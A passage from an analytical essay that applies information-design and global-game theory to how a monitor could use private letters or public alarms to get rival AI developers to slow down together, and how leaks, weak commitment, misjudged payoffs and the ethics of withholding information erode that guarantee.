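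The test should be a single round for a large sum, because a developer can't practise a slowdown. The experimenters would need about 80 pairs for each rule to distinguish one that works 60 percent of the time from one that works 80 percent. Cabrales and colleagues had four to eight independent groups per treatment. Repeating the experiment with groups of five and with teams of analysts from companies and ministries would bring it closer to the real case.

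If pairs slowed as often after the wide alarm as after the letters, the monitor should prefer the wide alarm, which is easier to explain and involves no secrets. If they raced after the wide alarm but slowed after letters 3 to 7, private signals would have an advantage. If they raced after both, the narrow alarm would be the best of the three rules, since players need only recognise when slowing alone is worthwhile.

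## What leaks, broken rules and uncertain payoffs do to the guarantee

Even if developers reason as the theorems assume, the guarantees still depend on letters staying private and on the monitor following its rule and knowing what each player believes and stands to lose. The calculations for the running example below are again inferences, not published results.

### When developers compare letters

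Under the random-number rule, developers whose letters have the numbers 40 and 41 both slow, because each thinks its rival slightly more likely than not to have a lower number. If they compare letters, that uncertainty disappears. The numbers don't show how high the danger is, so both developers put the chance of high danger at about one in seven, roughly as they would after the wide alarm, and racing is an equilibrium again. A slowdown is still guaranteed only when both letters have the number 1, which proves that the danger is high. This happens with probability 0.01, whereas the monitor could guarantee a slowdown with ten times that probability by publishing the state.

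The seven-letter rule holds up better because letter 1 carries real information about the danger. How much of the guarantee remains depends on who learns what and whether the other side knows they learned it.

| What the developers learn about each other's letters | Guaranteed probability that both slow |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| One reads the other's letters, and the other never suspects it | 0.70 |
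| They compare letters in a random tenth of cases, and both know when they have | 0.65 |
| A reads B's letters, and both know it | 0.38 |
| B reads A's letters, and both know it | 0.17 |
| They always compare letters | 0.17 |
| B learns of A's letter 1 one time in a hundred, and otherwise hears nothing | Under 0.01 |

Undetected spying does no harm, because the unsuspecting developer slows after every numbered letter, and the spy then gains by slowing too. Known spying does harm because it removes the doubt the chain relies on. If A openly reads B's letters, B still slows with letter 2, and A follows when it has letter 3 and sees that B has letter 2. But with letter 4, B knows that the danger is middling and that A knows B has letter 4, so nothing rules out racing.

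The last row is the most alarming. When B hears nothing, it considers letter 1 slightly less likely than before. Its expected gain from slowing was almost zero, so it now races, and A slows alone. The monitor could allow for a leak this small by covering slightly fewer middle-danger cases, but only if it expected the leak.

A developer may also leak on purpose. If A receives letter 1, it can reassure B by showing the letter. If A always does so, B infers from silence that A has letter 3, and the guarantee falls to 0.17. The monitor might prevent this by delivering its messages orally, because B has no more reason to believe an unproven claim to have letter 1 than a promise to slow.

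Morris and colleagues consider an adversary who can pass any part of any player's information to the others, after which the players choose the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. They prove that no private scheme then does better than the best public signal. The adversary can always make private letters public by sharing everything, and a public message leaves nothing to share. In the running example, the limit is the narrow alarm's 1/6. The result holds for any number of actions, provided the choices are strategic complements.

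Less hostile leaks do less damage. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2025), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, study a seller who privately advises three buyers. The seller always recommends a good product and recommends a bad one to the most sceptical buyer only once in a thousand times. If that buyer tells the others about advice not to buy, they know that the product is bad, and the seller's expected profit from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002. The seller can repair the scheme by advising against a good product at random half the time and recommending a bad one a quarter as often as before. The scheme then survives any single leak, with an expected profit from a bad product of about 0.22.

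For a sender who gains most when many receivers act together, the loss from this protection can double with each further leak. After a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of the number of receivers, private messages may be worth no more than public ones. With a handful of receivers, that is very few leaks. However, the receivers in this model are buyers who do not care what the others buy, so the result does not directly apply to a chain of developers.

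One of the paper's other repairs, which Haghtalab and colleagues call masking, does carry over. It gives the receiver whose message would do the most damage if leaked a message that never varies. In the running example, the monitor can use only letters 1, 2 and 3, so that B receives a 2 whenever the monitor wants a slowdown. B then has no secret to leak, and only A has to stay silent. The guarantee is 0.38, still more than twice the public alarm's.

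### A monitor that acts on what it knows

A government that learns how fragile a slowdown is might subsidise the players that slow or penalise those that race, as well as announcing what it has learned. The players will infer from the policy some of what the government knows. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) shows that this can bring back the multiple equilibria that private noise had removed. The government is then trapped, because self-fulfilling expectations determine both whether the players coordinate and which policy is best for it. The result can hold even if each player observes the policy with a small error.

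*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives an example that fits the slowdown with *c* = 0.6. Without intervention, the slowdown fails when θ is below 0.6. Suppose a government can raise the cost of racing, at an expense to itself of half the square of the increase. If it raised the cost by 0.5 whatever the value of θ, the policy would give no information about θ. The only equilibrium would then have a threshold of 0.1.

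If the government instead chooses its policy after learning θ, there is a continuum of equilibria. In each, it intervenes only when θ is in a middle range, and players who see the intervention conclude that θ is not very low and all slow down. The threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6, depending on how large an intervention players expect. In the worst equilibrium it is 0.6, the same as with no policy, so the government no longer has the guarantee.

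Some predictions still hold. An earlier version of the 2006 paper, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, finds that the policymaker intervenes only in a small range of moderate cases, which shrinks as the players' information improves. In Lukyanov's example, if players expect an increase of 0.5 and their readings err by at most 0.1, the government intervenes only when θ is between about 0.13 and 0.28. Lukyanov also warns that a forceful policy can act as a "signal of fear", so an emergency subsidy for slowing might persuade developers that the slowdown is about to fail.

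A monitor that only sends messages faces a similar temptation, though it is weaker under some designs. The narrow public alarm needs a lot of commitment, because the monitor must stay silent in eight of every nine middle-danger cases even though it wants a slowdown in all of them. The seven letters need less commitment, because each already leads both developers to slow and the monitor gains nothing by switching letters. But it also has no reason to draw them in the right proportions, and if developers suspect that it sends letter 1 whenever the danger is middling, that letter loses its meaning. The monitor would therefore have to let others inspect the procedure that draws the letters. Publishing repeatable tests requires the least trust, and the small releases that protect a faltering slowdown require honest reporting but no promise about later conduct.

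A monitor that keeps every promise it makes may also be unable to commit to a rule as a whole. Ziegler (2020), in *Adversarial Bilateral Information Design*, considers a research firm that runs drug trials for competing companies. Each contract specifies only that client's trials, so no client knows what its competitors will learn. Ziegler requires the firm's design to work whatever each client believes about the other contracts, and shows that a client's response then depends only on its own view of the drug. Evaluators who signed separate confidential contracts with each AI developer would be in the same position. Each developer would have to allow for a rival that had heard nothing and would race, so it would slow only if it thought high danger at least 60 percent likely. The guarantee would then fall to that of the public alarm.

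### Losses and beliefs the monitor has misjudged

The private rule can cover the whole middle state only if high danger contributes enough to offset it. Let *x* be what a developer loses by slowing alone in the middle state, which the running example sets at 3. The condition that the average potential be at least zero becomes

0.1 × 7 + 0.6 × (2 − *x*) ≥ 0,

so *x* can be at most about 3.17. An error of 6 percent in a number that nobody has measured is enough to break the guarantee. The two rules described earlier have even less room. The random-number rule fails when *x* exceeds about 3.1, and the seven-letter rule when it exceeds 3.01. In both cases the chain breaks at letter 2, and the guaranteed probability of a joint slowdown drops to 0.01 or less.

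The remedy is to design for a larger loss than the monitor expects, because developers that lose less will slow more readily. The table gives the limits of each rule's guarantee for every loss up to the one stated.

| Largest loss from slowing alone that the monitor allows for | Private letters | Public alarm | Publishing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
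| 6 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Private letters outperform the alarm throughout, but guarding against leaks, broken rules and uncertain payoffs uses up much of their advantage. All three rules lose their guarantee if it is wrong to assume that someone would be willing to slow alone in the high state.

How much a monitor should insure against a high loss depends on what it means by caution. *Persuasion without Priors* (2022) studies a sender who may know neither the audience's beliefs nor its payoffs. The sender chooses the rule that minimises the largest possible gap between what the rule achieves and what a fully informed sender could have achieved. Suppose a monitor knows only that the loss is between 3 and 6. If it wants the best guarantee across that range, it designs for 6 and gets 0.275. But if the loss turns out to be 3, it could have had 0.7, a gap of 0.425.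 If it wants to minimise the largest gap, it designs for 4.8 instead. It then gets 0.35 when the loss is below 4.8 and almost nothing when it is above, but its gap never exceeds 0.35.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, find that some persuasion problems are fragile when the sender is slightly uncertain about the audience's preferences, but that typical ones are not. This is somewhat reassuring if the monitor's errors are small and it leaves itself a margin, but not if it could be wrong about the loss by a factor of two.

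Developers may also disagree with the monitor about how likely high danger is. Suppose the probability of low danger stays at 0.3. If both developers think high danger is less than 8.75 percent likely, rather than 10 percent, the letters can no longer cover the whole middle state. When the developers disagree with each other, the less worried one is harder to persuade to slow, but the monitor can change the order in which they rely on one another. Suppose A thinks high danger is 10 percent likely and B thinks it is 6 percent likely. If each is equally likely to come first, the chain fails. The monitor can make slowing the only equilibrium again by letting B come second in 56.5 percent of the middle-danger cases and, to compensate A, letting A come second whenever the danger is high. Changing the order this way works as long as B's estimate is above about 5.4 percent and the monitor knows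 which developer is less worried.

The result that the best policy leads everyone to the same action is more robust. Inostroza and Pavan report in *Persuasion in Global Games with Application to Stress Testing* (2019) that it also holds for players whose beliefs could not have come from a shared starting view, and for players who can carry out only a few steps of reasoning.

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) takes the most cautious approach. The sender has a best guess about what else the receivers may learn and how they will play, but fears this guess is wrong. It first finds every policy that does best when Nature, acting as an opponent, supplies extra information and picks the response worst for the sender. Among those, it then chooses the one that does best if its guess is right.

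In the running example, this procedure leads back to publishing the state. Doing so guarantees 0.1 because Nature has nothing left to add, and no rule can guarantee more because Nature could always reveal the state itself. The narrow alarm guarantees almost nothing. After it sounds, developers think high danger is barely more than 60 percent likely, so an extra signal from Nature that is nearly always slightly reassuring would usually push them below 60 percent and back to racing. To guarantee 0.1, a rule must therefore report high danger separately from everything else. Once it does, a monitor that expects developers to coordinate on slowing has every reason to announce the middle state clearly too. Dworczak and Pavan likewise identify conditions under which robustness requires separating certain states, and they qualify the claim that it calls for more disclosure than ordinary persuasion.

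It is hard to know whether a monitor's picture of the players is close enough to predict the outcome. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on without end. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) show in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* that two patterns of information are sure to produce similar outcomes in every game only if, with high probability, it is common *p*-belief, for *p* close to 1, that the players' beliefs under the two are close. A monitor could therefore accurately measure what developers think of the danger, what they think their rivals think, and several levels beyond that, and still predict the wrong outcome. The letters use this sensitivity to remove racing, but it also means that private doubts the monitor has missed could bring racing back.

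### A few unequal players

No single player can spoil a slowdown among many players, but either of two states can end a slowdown between them by refusing, so the monitor must be right about both.

Inequality between the players need not weaken the guarantee. Suppose that in the middle state the leader loses 4.5 by slowing alone and gains 0.5 by slowing with the laggard, while the laggard loses 1.5 by slowing alone and gains 3.5 by slowing with the leader, so the averages are the same as before. Private letters can still guarantee 0.7 if the laggard comes first in four of every five middle-danger cases. The public alarm's guarantee rises from 0.17 to about 0.23, because only the laggard now has to be willing to slow alone, and the leader follows.

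The help ends when the leader would lose by slowing even if its rival slowed too. If that loss were 2, the leader would follow advice to slow in at most 0.25 of the middle state's 0.6 probability. No rule, public or private, could then make the probability of a joint slowdown higher than 0.35, even in the best equilibrium. A country that believes it is about to win may be in this position.

Morris and colleagues allow a weaker assumption in place of a dominance state: the players can be ordered so that each has some state in which it would slow if those before it did. They show that no weaker condition would work, because without such an order no signal rule can ensure even a small chance that everyone slows. With five developers, one willing to slow first might therefore be enough, but each of the other four must be willing to follow in some state the monitor can credibly report.

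The monitor must also be free to use as many different letters as it needs. Suppose that in every state except the most dangerous, racing remains an equilibrium and any player who stopped racing alone would be strictly worse off. Then for any fixed limit on the number of different letters, the guarantee shrinks to zero as the most dangerous state becomes less likely. A monitor whose lawyers allow only three grades of warning therefore gets a useful guarantee only if there is a substantial chance of high danger.

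### Whether a monitor may withhold what it knows

Every rule that guarantees more than publication does so by withholding information. Under the seven-letter rule, A receives letter 1 for 0.066 of the middle state's probability and slows because it thinks high danger is likely. If A had known the true state and expected B to race, it would have raced.

The best defence is that neither developer would regret slowing, even if the monitor later revealed the danger and the rival's choice. Both developers slow after every numbered letter, and in the middle state each gains 2 by slowing when its rival does. If the rule also recommended slowing in the low state, each developer would regret slowing there, because it would find that it had given up 4.

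The letters also don't deceive developers who know the rule. Developers could agree to the rule before anyone knows the state, much as patients in a blinded drug trial agree not to know which treatment they receive. A developer that prefers joint slowing to joint racing would have reason to agree, but one that prefers joint racing would not, and for it the rule is closer to manipulation than to help.

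Inostroza and Pavan similarly defend bank regulators against critics who find European stress tests too vague. They argue that a good test should be transparent in the sense that it helps investors coordinate, which does not require regulators to reveal everything they found. Not all regulators agree. The paper quotes Piers Haben, a director of the European Banking Authority, who said in 2016 that "we need to move away from simple pass/fail policies".

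The case against withholding information is strongest for people outside the game. Legislators, independent researchers and the public also bear the danger, and to prepare for it they need to know whether it is middling or high, but the no-regret test counts only the developers' gains. Letters that keep the two companies in doubt also keep everyone else in doubt, because the companies would see anything published. Publishing later helps only if the stops are hard to reverse by then, because racing is still an equilibrium in the middle state and a full account could restart the race.

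Withholding is also hard to supervise. Nobody can tell from a single letter whether the monitor followed its rule, and a joint slowdown may happen only once, so there may be no record to check the proportions against. If an institute is known for graded warnings, other audiences might discount its plain ones, for example on bioweapons or fraud. Anyone who wants to dismiss a finding could accuse the institute of playing the companies against each other.

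These objections are weaker against the narrow public alarm than against private letters, because everyone gets the same message and a parliament can debate the alarm's rule. But the alarm still doesn't reveal whether the danger is high or middling, and it guarantees much less. There is a good case for private letters only if the developers have agreed to the rule in advance, an outside auditor can inspect the draw, and the monitor uses numbered letters only in states where every developer would want to slow if it knew that the others would. Even then, the monitor should immediately publish anything that people outside the race need to protect themselves, although this weakens the guarantee.
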